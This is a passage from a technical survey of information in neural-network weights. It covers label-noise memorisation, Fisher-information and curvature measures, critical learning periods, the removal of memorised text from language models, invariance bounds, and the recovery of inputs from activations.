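With an improper prior, they lose the absolute count of bits and with it, as they acknowledge, the guarantee on test error that a PAC-Bayes theorem would otherwise provide. The improper prior also weakens the argument for the threshold. With a proper prior, the penalty can never be less than I(w;D). If the network could also ignore the labels with zero penalty by leaving its weights distributed as P, memorising random labels could not lower the training objective at any β of 1 or more. This is no longer guaranteed when the prior is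 improper. The transition still appears near 1, but this is an experimental finding about how the penalty changes as a network stores labels.

*Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proposes a proper prior that keeps the KL divergence finite. Choosing the prior P remains a general problem because the prior that makes the average KL divergence equal to I(w;D) is q(w), which is unknown. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) still calls it an open challenge to define and quantify the information in weights.

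### Training without the penalty

Most networks are trained without an explicit penalty on information. Achille and Soatto argue that stochastic gradient descent imposes one implicitly, through gradient noise and a tendency to find flat minima. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels completely, so if ordinary training does minimise a loss of this form, its implicit β must have been below 1 in those runs.

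Like Yang and colleagues' theorem, the decomposition is not very informative when labels are clean. The overfitting term cannot exceed the intrinsic error, which is close to zero on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network and their plain network both fitted the true labels perfectly, so all four terms were close to zero for both, yet the Inception network did far better on test images. The overfitting term measures memorisation of label noise, which is only one way a network can fail to generalise.

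### Limiting label-noise information directly

For label noise, Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, make the connection precise. They treat the data distribution as fixed, so θ drops out, and split I(w;D) into I(w;**x**), the information about the inputs, and I(w;**y**|**x**), the information about the labels given the inputs. Their theorem bounds the expected error rate r on the n training labels. For k classes, with entropies in bits, its simpler form is

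$$r\log_2(k-1) + H(r) \;\ge\; H(y|x) - \frac{I(w;\mathbf y|\mathbf x)}{n}$$

H(r) is the entropy of an event with probability r, and H(y|x) is the uncertainty of one label given its input. By Fano's inequality, the left-hand side is the most uncertainty that can remain about a label when predictions are wrong at rate r. The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains given the weights. A network that fits its labels perfectly has r = 0, so its weights must hold at least H(y|x) of information per example. For random labels in ten classes, that is 2.30 nats. This minimum holds for every training algorithm and doesn't require choosing a prior.

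Harutyunyan and colleagues consider MNIST with 80% of the labels changed to a random wrong class. If the weights hold no label-noise information, the network must get at least 80% of the training labels wrong, which is the error rate a perfect digit recogniser would have on these labels. If the weights hold 1 bit of label-noise information per example, the minimum error rate falls to 40.5%.

They then looked for a training method that would keep this information low. Labels reach the weights only through the gradients, so the weights can't hold more label information than the gradients carried. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the network's final scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label. Their method, LIMIT, removes the label from this expression.

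1. The classifier predicts probabilities for an image.
2. A second network, which receives only the image, makes its own guess at the label.
3. The gradient for the classifier is the difference between the two predictions.
4. The second network trains on the actual label, with a penalty on the size of the gradients it produces.

The table gives test accuracy for one version of LIMIT, for ordinary cross-entropy, and for DMI, a loss function designed for noisy labels. In the last column, the second network started from a classifier already trained on the noisy labels. "Similar-class" noise relabels some cats as dogs, for example. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs, roughly 40% of them mislabelled.

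| Training labels | Cross-entropy | DMI | LIMIT | LIMIT with pre-trained second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% random noise | 87.2% | 88.8% | 97.7% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, no added noise | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random noise | 69.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% random noise | 38.8% | 38.9% | 35.8% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% similar-class noise | 81.8% | 89.6% | 84.2% | 90.0% |
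| Clothing1M | 68.9% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 70.5% |

LIMIT helped most with random noise on MNIST. In an earlier version of the MNIST experiment, it also kept training accuracy at about 20%, the ideal value, while dropout and weight decay only delayed memorisation. LIMIT's gains were smaller on Clothing1M, where labelling mistakes depend on the photograph. The CIFAR-10 figures come from a single run for each setting.

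The theory does not fully explain these gains. The classifier would receive no label information if the second network were independent of the labels, but the second network trains on them and can pass on what it memorises. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that the penalty on gradient size was essential for preventing this. The pre-trained version often gave the best accuracy, although its second network was the most exposed to the noisy labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues also did not measure I(w;**y**|**x**) in the trained networks.

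### Looking for the noise in the predictions

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) avoid measuring the weights. They instead measure how much a network's prediction for a training image reveals about the image's noisy label once the true class is known. If the noise depends only on the class, the image itself adds no information about that label, so any such information in the predictions must have come from the training labels through the weights.

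This can detect memorisation that accuracy misses. For example, a network that always answered with the class after the noisy label would never reproduce a noisy label, but every noisy label could be worked out from its answers.

In 89 runs on MNIST, the measure rose as the network fitted the wrong labels. It stayed close to zero on test images with newly drawn noisy labels, which the network could not have memorised. The measure was close to the minimum that Fano's inequality gives from training accuracy alone, so in these runs it added little to a count of the wrong labels the network reproduced. It covers only what appears in the predictions, and the weights may hold more. Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions to one architecture, two small datasets and artificial noise.

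## Curvature as a measure of what the weights hold

Achille and Soatto's penalty requires a special training procedure that learns a noise level for every weight. For a network already trained in the ordinary way, a researcher can instead calculate how much noise the weights would tolerate. This tolerance depends on the curvature of the loss around those weights, because a weight tolerates little noise, and so needs many bits, only where the loss rises steeply.

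### A code chosen by the researcher

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, define the information in the weights using a pre-distribution P, which the researcher chooses before seeing the training set D, and a post-distribution Q, chosen afterwards. The best Q minimises the same kind of loss as before: the expected cross-entropy L, summed over the training set, plus β times KL(Q‖P). The information in the weights is the value of KL(Q‖P) at this minimum.

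The new names reflect a change of meaning. Earlier work called P and Q a prior and a posterior, which suggests Bayesian beliefs about the weights. Here the weights are fixed after training, and Q describes hypothetical noise that the researcher adds to measure precision. This noise need not resemble the variation between training runs. The paper compares choosing a code to choosing a unit of measurement.

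Setting P to the unknown average of Q over all possible training sets gives Shannon's measure, I(w;D), as before. Using Gaussian distributions instead gives a quantity researchers can estimate.

### How much noise the loss tolerates

Let P be a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation λ for every weight, and let Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w\* with covariance Σ. Near a minimum, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and a small change δ in the weights raises it by about ½δᵀHδ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Wider noise raises the expected loss, while narrower noise raises the KL divergence. The best compromise is

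$$\Sigma^* = \beta\left(H + \frac{\beta}{\lambda^2}I\right)^{-1}$$

The paper has β/2 in both places where β appears here, because it expands the loss without the usual factor of ½.

Along a direction with curvature h, the variance of the noise is therefore β/(h + β/λ²). In a steep direction this is about β/h, so the noise is narrow. In a perfectly flat direction it is λ², the same as under P, so the code spends no bits on precision there. A larger β allows more noise everywhere. Substituting Σ\* into the KL divergence gives, in nats,

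$$KL(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{2\lambda^2} + \frac12\sum_i\left[\ln(1+a_i) - \frac{a_i}{1+a_i}\right],\qquad a_i = \frac{\lambda^2 h_i}{\beta}$$

The table shows the contribution of a single direction to the sum when λ and β are both 1.

| Curvature h | Standard deviation of the noise | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5.9 |

In a steep direction, a hundredfold increase in curvature adds about 3.3 bits, enough for one more decimal digit of precision. Doubling λ adds nearly one bit for every steep direction, so the absolute total depends on the choice of P.

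The Hessian of a large network is too big to compute, and away from a minimum some of its curvatures are negative. Achille, Paolini and Soatto replace it with the Fisher information matrix

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big[\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)\,\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)^{\top}\big]$$

Changing the weights by δ shifts the network's output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F is computed with labels drawn from the network's own predictions, and it has no negative eigenvalues. When a network predicts nearly all its training labels correctly, the Hessian of the average loss is close to F, so the Hessian of the loss summed over N examples is close to NF.

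F also falls as a network becomes more confident. For a classifier with two labels and a single score, the Fisher information about the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one label. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A drop in Fisher information can therefore reflect more certain predictions rather than a loss of stored information.

### Why gradient noise might reduce Shannon information

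The Gaussian measure, averaged over training sets, is an upper bound on I(w;D), but the bound can be very loose. Achille, Paolini and Soatto argue that stochastic gradient descent still links the two, so training that lowers the Fisher information also lowers I(w;D).

The argument starts from the fact that the Fisher information F does not depend on the true labels. For any given weights, two tasks that label the same images differently have the same F, and so the same flat and steep regions.

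Their second premise is that gradient noise drives the weights out of sharp minima faster than out of flat ones. They support it with a result from physics, the Eyring–Kramers law, for the expected time τ to escape from a minimum w\* over the lowest pass wˢ. Leaving out a factor that depends only on the pass, their version can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \propto \sqrt{\frac{|F(w^s)|}{|F(w^*)|}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{L(w^s)-L(w^*)}{T}\right)$$

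The temperature T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Quadrupling the determinant |F(w\*)| halves the expected escape time. Raising T does not change this square-root dependence, but it reduces the effect of the pass's height, so curvature has more influence on where the weights end up.

The third premise connects these preferences to Shannon's measure. If training favours the same flat regions whatever the labels are, runs on different training sets tend to finish in the same places, where the weights tolerate a lot of noise. The noisy weights then carry less information about which training set produced them. Suppose there is only one weight, and changing the training data moves its final value by s. The tolerated noise has a standard deviation of about √(β/F), so the amount of information depends on the ratio s√(F/β). The ratio is lower if the minimum is flatter,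 which reduces F, or if training is more stable, which reduces s.

The second premise has the weakest theoretical support. The escape formula assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, and the paper acknowledges that it does not apply to stochastic gradient descent, whose noise varies greatly with direction. The paper relies instead on later extensions and experiments to support the general tendency towards flat minima. The formula also cannot be applied literally to large networks, because they commonly have perfectly flat directions, and even one makes the determinant in the formula zero.

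The third premise relies on an approximation that assumes the weights almost identify a single training set, which is awkward for an argument that the weights hold little information about that set.

The paper illustrates stability with a convolutional network trained first on the MNIST digits 2 to 9 and then on 0 and 1. Replacing one training image while keeping the same random seed moved the final weights only a short distance relative to the tolerated noise. This experiment compared only two training runs, so it is not a broad test of the idea.

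### Evidence from a toy model and CIFAR-10

Achille, Paolini and Soatto tested the argument on a model simple enough for them to estimate Shannon's measure. Each training set has 100 numbers drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean chosen uniformly between −1 and 1. The task is to estimate the mean. The model's output is a fixed function φ(θ) of its parameter θ, and several values of θ give the same output. Because φ is steeper near zero, equally good solutions differ in sharpness.

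Training with smaller batches, which make the gradients noisier, ended further from the steep region. The Fisher information and Shannon's measure both fell in a similar pattern. The weights held the most information when each batch contained the entire training set. These results match the argument's prediction, although the model's designers built in the choice between sharp and flat solutions.

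With the best Gaussian P, the information in the weights was 4,000 to 5,000 nats, compared with about 4 nats by Shannon's measure. The paper describes the example as one-dimensional, which implies that the model has a single parameter. If so, the larger figure is hard to reconcile with the Gaussian formula, because 4,000 nats would require noise narrower than P by a factor of about e⁴⁰⁰⁰. The similar trends in the two measures are therefore better evidence than the size of the gap between them.

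On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs with different batch sizes and measured the trace of F, the sum of its curvatures. Smaller batches gave a much lower trace. But smaller batches also mean more updates in 30 epochs, so the lower trace may only reflect a more confident network.

They also trained the network on only the first few classes. The Fisher information was lower with fewer classes, which they took as a sign that it reflects how much there is to learn. But removing classes also removes training images, so the experiment does not separate the complexity of the task from the amount of data. In another test, a small network learned to classify points in a plane. The log-determinant of F rose as the boundary between the classes became more complex, with small bumps when the network learned a new feature.

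### Critical learning periods

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) tracks Fisher information through training to study how early experience affects a network. The experiments imitate cataracts in young animals, which can permanently impair vision if treated too late.

They blurred the CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After a certain number of epochs they restored the sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained on sharp images throughout. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm when they began around epoch 30, and little or none when they began late in training.

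The type of deficit mattered too. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels had no lasting effect. Replacing the images with white noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains nothing useful. Achille, Rovere and Soatto suggest that blurred images teach the network, wrongly, that there is no fine detail to look for.

During normal training, the trace of F rose quickly at first and then fell, while test accuracy continued to improve slowly. The harm done by a temporary blur followed a similar curve, peaking at about the same epochs. The paper interprets the rise as memorisation and the fall as forgetting or reorganisation.

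They also measured the Fisher information in each layer. Without blur, most of it was in the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, most of it was in the higher layers, and it stayed there once the images were sharp again. If the blur ended earlier, some of it moved back to the middle layers.

The total also remained higher after a period of blur, even though the network performed worse. Achille, Rovere and Soatto propose that the network had to memorise labels one by one because the images were too corrupted to classify. This is possible, but they did not test it directly, and an image of 8 by 8 pixels still contains some information about its class.

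The experiments show that early training can have lasting effects and that Fisher information tracks the sensitive period, but not that a change in Fisher information causes it. The later fall in Fisher information could partly be due to its shrinking as predictions approach certainty. Achille, Rovere and Soatto note that performance was mostly determined during the early phase, so the sharpness of the final minimum may be a side effect rather than a cause of good generalisation.

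### Sharp and flat versions of the same network

A more basic objection is that two networks can compute the same function but have very different curvatures. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) prove this for ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output unchanged, but it can make the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian arbitrarily large.

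Suppose a network with two weights computes θ₂·ReLU(θ₁x), its only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The table compares two solutions with zero loss. The last column uses the Gaussian measure with λ and β equal to 1.

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Output for input 1 | Largest curvature | Information, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 51.8 |

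The two networks give the same answer to every input, so they generalise equally well despite their different curvature. Dinh and colleagues prove that measuring flatness as the volume of the region with nearly the same loss does not help, since this volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network, except in degenerate cases where a whole layer is zero.

KL divergence does not change when P and Q are both re-expressed in new coordinates, but in the table the weights change while P stays fixed. Most of the extra information comes from the size of θ₁, which is far from the centre of P, and only about 1.6 nats come from the sharper curvature. The Gaussian measure therefore applies to a particular set of weights under a particular code, and a better code might describe the same function in fewer nats.

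The objection is strongest against the claim that flatness alone explains generalisation. Flatness could still be informative when comparing networks trained in similar ways, because the objection does not show that ordinary training often reaches such lopsided solutions. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure intended to avoid the problem.

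Even among networks that training does reach, flatness does not reliably predict generalisation. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) find that for two-layer ReLU networks, flatness guarantees generalisation in some settings, but in others some of the flattest networks fail to generalise. In some settings of this second kind, algorithms that seek flat minima also fail. In others they still find solutions that generalise, so something besides flatness must account for their success.

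### Where language models keep memorised text

The trace and the log-determinant combine all directions in weight space into a single number, so they don't show which directions a network uses to store memorised examples. Earlier studies found that the loss on an individual memorised example is sharply curved, which makes sense if a small disturbance is enough to destroy an exact memory. Some of these studies measure curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that for image generators this kind of curvature can indicate when a model has begun to memorise, but not how often it copies a particular image.

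Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, averaged the curvature over many examples and found the opposite, that memorised text depended more on directions with low average curvature. They tested this by removing those directions from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix to be edited, record the activations going in and the gradients at its output.
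2. Use these records to approximate the Fisher information of the matrix. The approximation, called K-FAC, breaks the matrix into simple components and gives each a curvature.
3. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

They applied this to two of the three matrices in the feed-forward part of layers 23, 24 and 25. To test recall, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could complete famous historical quotations. The table compares the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, and with SVD, which removes components of a weight matrix by size, without measuring curvature. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

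| Model | Memorised passages recalled | Quotations recalled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

Unlike BalancedSubnet, the curvature edit needs no list of passages to forget, although Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. SVD performed about as well on this model, so the result alone does not show that curvature is the best way to find memorised text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the quotations, reducing recall to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

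An image classifier gives a cleaner test, because the researchers know which labels it had to memorise. They trained one with 10% of its labels randomised. After the edit, the network gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned enough to classify many of the mislabelled images correctly, but the memorised labels were overriding what it had learned.

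The edited language model also lost other abilities, though to different degrees.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones, dropping by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives.

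Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialised directions that few inputs use. They acknowledge that low average curvature does not distinguish a memorised answer from a precise mechanism that the model rarely uses. The edit therefore cannot show whether the model had memorised its sums or was calculating them.

### Random images, wrong labels and memorised tasks

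In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on networks small enough for each layer's Fisher matrix to be computed exactly. They added 500 images of Gaussian noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-20 until it classified every training image correctly. They projected the weights of one layer onto its top k Fisher eigenvectors, the k directions with the highest average curvature.

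In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough to restore nearly all the accuracy on CIFAR-10, for both training and test images. Accuracy on the memorised noise images was still only about 30%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In the last layer, accuracy on all three sets rose together as k increased. Memorised images can therefore depend on low-curvature directions in one layer but not in another.

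The second experiment used ordinary images but gave 10% of them wrong labels. The result depended on the data used to compute F. When Bernstein and colleagues used only correctly labelled images, projecting one of the late convolutional layers weakened the memorised labels and partly restored the true ones. When they included mislabelled images, projecting that layer separated mislabelled from correctly labelled images much less clearly. Projecting all the layers together separated them only when F came from correctly labelled images. This limits the method's practical use, because someone who wants to remove the effect of wrong labels often does not know which labels are wrong.

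They also studied a small transformer that had to infer a rule from examples in its input. Each input was a sequence of pairs (x, y), where y was a weighted sum of the five numbers in x. The weights defined the task and stayed the same throughout a sequence, and in training they came from a limited set. The model first learned to infer new weights from the examples, but with further training it memorised the set and became worse at new tasks. Projecting the feed-forward part of the second of its three blocks recovered about half of the lost performance on new tasks but worsened performance on the memorised ones. Applying the same projection to any other part of the model worsened performance on both kinds of task.

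A simplified linear model shows why such edits can also do damage. Its inputs contain some informative features and some random ones, which Bernstein and colleagues compare to a barcode. In a finite training set, the random features correlate by chance with the errors in the labels, so the model uses them to fit those errors. Deleting the random features improves predictions. But if an informative feature varies too little, its direction becomes mixed with the random ones, and cutting the low-curvature directions also removes useful information. In that case, keeping every direction is better when few labels are wrong.

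### Many small contributions

These results appear to conflict with Achille and Soatto's finding that the information needed to fit random labels keeps growing with the number of examples, while the information needed for real labels levels off. Low-curvature directions contribute few bits to the Gaussian measure, so if memorised examples depend on these directions, it is not obvious how those examples can add so much to the total.

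Both recent papers supply part of the answer. F is an average over examples, so a direction that matters for every example keeps its full curvature, while a direction that matters for only one of N examples has its curvature divided by N. The loss on a memorised example can therefore be sharply curved and still contribute almost nothing to the average. Merullo and colleagues describe the curvatures of individual examples as largely cancelling out, but "diluted" is more accurate because no example can contribute negative curvature to F.

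The rest of the answer is an inference from the Gaussian formula, not a result from either paper. The formula uses the curvature of the summed loss, which is N times that of the average loss, so the dilution disappears. Suppose 50,000 examples share 50 directions, each with a curvature of 100 per example. Suppose also that the network has memorised 500 of the examples, and that each of these has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that example alone. With λ and β equal to 1, and leaving out the term for the weights' size, the totals are as follows.

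| | Average curvature | Summed curvature | Bits per direction | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 shared directions | 100 | 5,000,000 | 10.4 | 520 |
| 500 individual directions | 0.002 | 100 | 2.6 | 1,308 |

Each individual direction has a tiny average curvature and takes only a quarter as many bits as a shared one, but together the individual directions take more than twice as many bits as the shared ones. Memorising ten times as many examples would multiply the total for the individual directions by ten, while doubling the size of the training set would add only half a bit to each shared direction. This roughly matches the contrast that Achille and Soatto observed, since logarithmic growth can look like levelling off.

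Bernstein and colleagues took the Fisher matrix of a single memorised noise image and removed its top nine directions from the network. Accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images fell by less than one point. The noise images must therefore share some directions, so counting each image separately would overstate the total. For mislabelled photographs, the same procedure left accuracy on the memorised labels at 99.8%, which is closer to the idealised case of one direction for each example.

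## From few bits in the weights to invariant representations

A trained network's weights hold information about past data, and its activations represent new inputs, so having few bits in the weights does not obviously determine how the network will represent a new photograph. In the 2018 journal version of *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto argue that few bits in the weights lead to few bits in the activations, and that activations with few bits must ignore nuisances. The second step holds for any representation, not only those produced by networks.

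### Minimal representations ignore nuisances

Let x be the input, y the label, z the activation and n a nuisance, such as the position of a black square that covers part of a handwritten digit. The nuisance is independent of the label and affects z only through x. If z is sufficient, then

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y)$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. By the data processing inequality, z cannot carry more information about the label and the nuisance together than about the input, so I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x).
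2. The left-hand side splits into I(z;n) + I(z;y|n).
3. Since y and n are independent, I(z;y|n) is at least I(z;y), which equals I(x;y) for a sufficient representation. Subtracting it gives the result.

Suppose the ten digits are equally likely, the square has 16 equally likely positions, and nothing else varies. Suppose also that the square never makes the digit unreadable. The input then has 3.32 + 4 = 7.32 bits of entropy.

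| What z keeps | I(z;x), bits | Upper limit on I(z;n), bits |
|---|---|---|
| The digit and the exact position | 7.32 | 4 |
| The digit and which half of the image the square is in | 4.32 | 1 |
| The digit only | 3.32 | 0 |

All three representations reach the limit. Achille and Soatto prove that some nuisance always comes within H(y|x) of it. One such nuisance is a random seed, independent of the label, that generates the input when combined with the label. The seed accounts for everything in the input that the label does not determine. If the input determines the label, H(y|x) is zero, and a sufficient representation is maximally insensitive to nuisances exactly when it is minimal.

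The theorem concerns all nuisances at once. A representation that records the slant of the handwriting is not minimal, but it may still contain no information about the square. The representation must also be sufficient, because a constant contains no information about any nuisance but is useless.

### A bound for one layer with noisy weights

The first step, from weights to activations, uses the total correlation between a layer's units, which can be written in terms of entropies:

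$$TC(z) = \sum_i H(z_i) - H(z)$$

The total correlation is zero when the units are independent. If two units copy the same fair coin flip, their entropies add to 2 bits but their joint entropy is 1 bit, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

Achille and Soatto consider a layer that computes weighted sums of its inputs. Each weight has independent log-normal noise, as in their penalty, and the logarithm of the noise has variance α. The units are then independent of one another for a given input, so I(z;x) + TC(z) equals the sum of the information each unit carries about the input.

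That information is easy to calculate if the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and the activations are roughly Gaussian. The noise accounts for a fraction 1 − e^(−α) of a unit's variance, so the unit carries about −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)) nats. For a layer of d units, the result is

$$g(\alpha) \le \frac{I(z;x)+TC(z)}{d} \le g(\alpha) + c,\qquad g(\alpha) = -\tfrac12\ln(1-e^{-\alpha})$$

The slack c accounts for how the noise varies from one input to another. It is at most 1 and shrinks as the number of inputs to the layer grows, provided extreme input values are not too common.

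Achille and Soatto express the bound in terms of information in the weights by setting α = exp(−Ĩ/k), where Ĩ is their penalty and k is the number of weights. The exponent appears to lack a factor of 2. If all weights have the same α and the arbitrary constant in their penalty formula is set to zero, the formula gives Ĩ = −½k ln α, so α should be exp(−2Ĩ/k).

| Information per weight, nats | α, corrected | g(α), nats per unit | α, as published | g(α), nats per unit |
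|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 1.15 | 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 2.30 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.1 | 1.18 |

The missing factor changes the numbers but not the direction of the relationship. With the correction, a unit in a layer with little noise carries about as many nats as a single weight.

The bound applies to a sum, which can fall without any loss of information about the input. If one of the two units copying the coin flip becomes constant, the sum drops from 2 bits to 1, but the layer still carries 1 bit about the flip. The bound also depends only on the noise, so it would be the same for untrained weights with the same α. Noise in the weights lowers both counts, but the theorem does not link any particular piece of information in the training set to the activations.

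In a network with several layers, the last layer cannot carry more information about the input than any earlier layer, by the data processing inequality. Achille and Soatto therefore take the smallest value of d × (g(α) + 1) over the layers as the bound. This bound can be very loose because it discards the total correlation and counts only the narrowest layer, although every layer may lose information. The slack alone contributes up to 1 nat per unit, or 512 nats for a layer of 512 units, while encoding a label with ten classes takes only 2.30 nats. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the bound gives the size of the bottleneck, not how much information about the input passes through it.

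### Digits behind clutter

The whole argument was tested on MNIST digits with ten 4-by-4-pixel squares added at random positions, where the nuisance n was the arrangement of the squares. Classifiers were trained with different values of β, the penalty on information in the weights. For each one, an estimate was made of I(z;n), the mutual information between the representation z and the nuisance.

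The estimate came from a second network, a discriminator. It took an activation and an arrangement of squares as input, and classified the activation as coming from an image with that arrangement or from an image drawn at random. If the discriminator is ideal and assigns probability D to the second class, then ln((1 − D)/D) equals ln(p(z|n)/p(z)). Averaging this over matching pairs gives I(z;n).

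As the theory predicts, the estimated information about the squares fell as β rose and the weights held less information, while information about the digit stayed nearly constant. But Achille and Soatto warn that the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate, because a real discriminator is not ideal. A weak discriminator can produce an underestimate, and an overconfident one can produce an overestimate. The curve is therefore better evidence of a trend than of how many bits about the squares remained.

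### Irrelevant labels under ordinary training

The digit classifiers had noisy weights and an explicit penalty. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect in networks trained without either. They measured usable information, the entropy of a variable minus the test cross-entropy of a small nonlinear probe that predicts the variable from the activations. Like any probe-based measure, it can miss information that is present.

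The first task came from neuroscience. The input describes a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green, placed at random on the left and right. The network must choose the side whose target matches the checkerboard's dominant colour. It needs the colour only to work out the side. In a small ReLU network, the last layer ended with 1 bit of usable information about the side and almost none about the colour.

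When Kleinman and colleagues first trained the network for 20 epochs to report the colour, and then to report the side, colour information fell but remained well above zero. Longer pretraining left more colour information and made the network perform worse on new data.

They also trained a ResNet-18 to predict only whether a CIFAR-10 image's class number was odd or even. Information about the exact class rose early in training, then fell from around epoch 100 until almost nothing remained beyond odd or even. This decline occurred only with batches of 128 images or fewer. It occurred at initial learning rates of 0.05 and above, but at 0.01 the information rose and stayed. With an All-CNN the decline was incomplete. A network trained to predict CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories ended with little extra information about the 100 exact classes, but showed no visible rise and fall.

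These results fit the claim that gradient noise makes late layers discard information the task does not need. Small batches also lowered the Fisher information in the ResNet-18 that Achille, Paolini and Soatto trained on CIFAR-10. However, the two findings come from separate experiments, so they don't show that fewer bits in the weights caused the activations to lose information. Small batches and high learning rates could have produced each effect independently.

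### Inputs recovered from late layers

People can reconstruct much of an image from a classifier's late layers, which is an obvious objection to any claim that trained networks have minimal activations. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) describes a method that takes a layer's activations and searches for an image that would produce them. The first few layers are close to an invertible code of the image, and some visual elements are recognisable even in reconstructions from the last layer, which has only 1,000 numbers.

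Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained networks to reconstruct images from activations. Each network learned to predict the average of all natural images that could have produced a given set of activations, so details that the activations do not determine come out blurred. From the last layers of AlexNet, and even from its class probabilities, the networks recovered the colours of an image and the rough positions of large objects, although an ImageNet label requires neither.

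Some of what appears in a reconstruction comes from the decoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted older image descriptors computed from greyscale photographs, and their networks often coloured grass and sky correctly, although the descriptors contained no colour. A decoder can learn that lawns are usually green, but it cannot easily infer an object's position in this way.

The same experiments show that AlexNet discards a lot of information about the image. The reconstruction error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. When Dosovitskiy and Brox retrained AlexNet's layers to help with reconstruction, the error from the higher layers was much lower. The same architecture can therefore carry more of the image than it does after training for classification, although even then its activations are far from minimal.

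For language models, the objection now rests on exact recovery of the input rather than on blurry pictures. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under certain conditions different input texts give a transformer different internal representations, both at initialisation and after training. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two texts that shared a representation, and their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact text from hidden activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the recovery problem has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

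An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to the model's output probabilities. This would mean that even the output of such a model identifies the whole prompt, though the proofs assume real numbers and computers store numbers with finite precision.

None of this contradicts the 2018 bound, which applies to layers with noisy weights. Ordinary networks have α = 0, which makes the bound infinite, so it offers no guarantee for them. Their exact mutual information is infinite or constant anyway.

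### Effective information

In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille and colleagues respond to the reconstruction objection by trying to measure the information the trained network itself uses, rather than what a separate decoder could extract from its activations. They argue that the network cannot be relying on a feature of the input if changing the weights can remove that feature from the activations while barely affecting the output.

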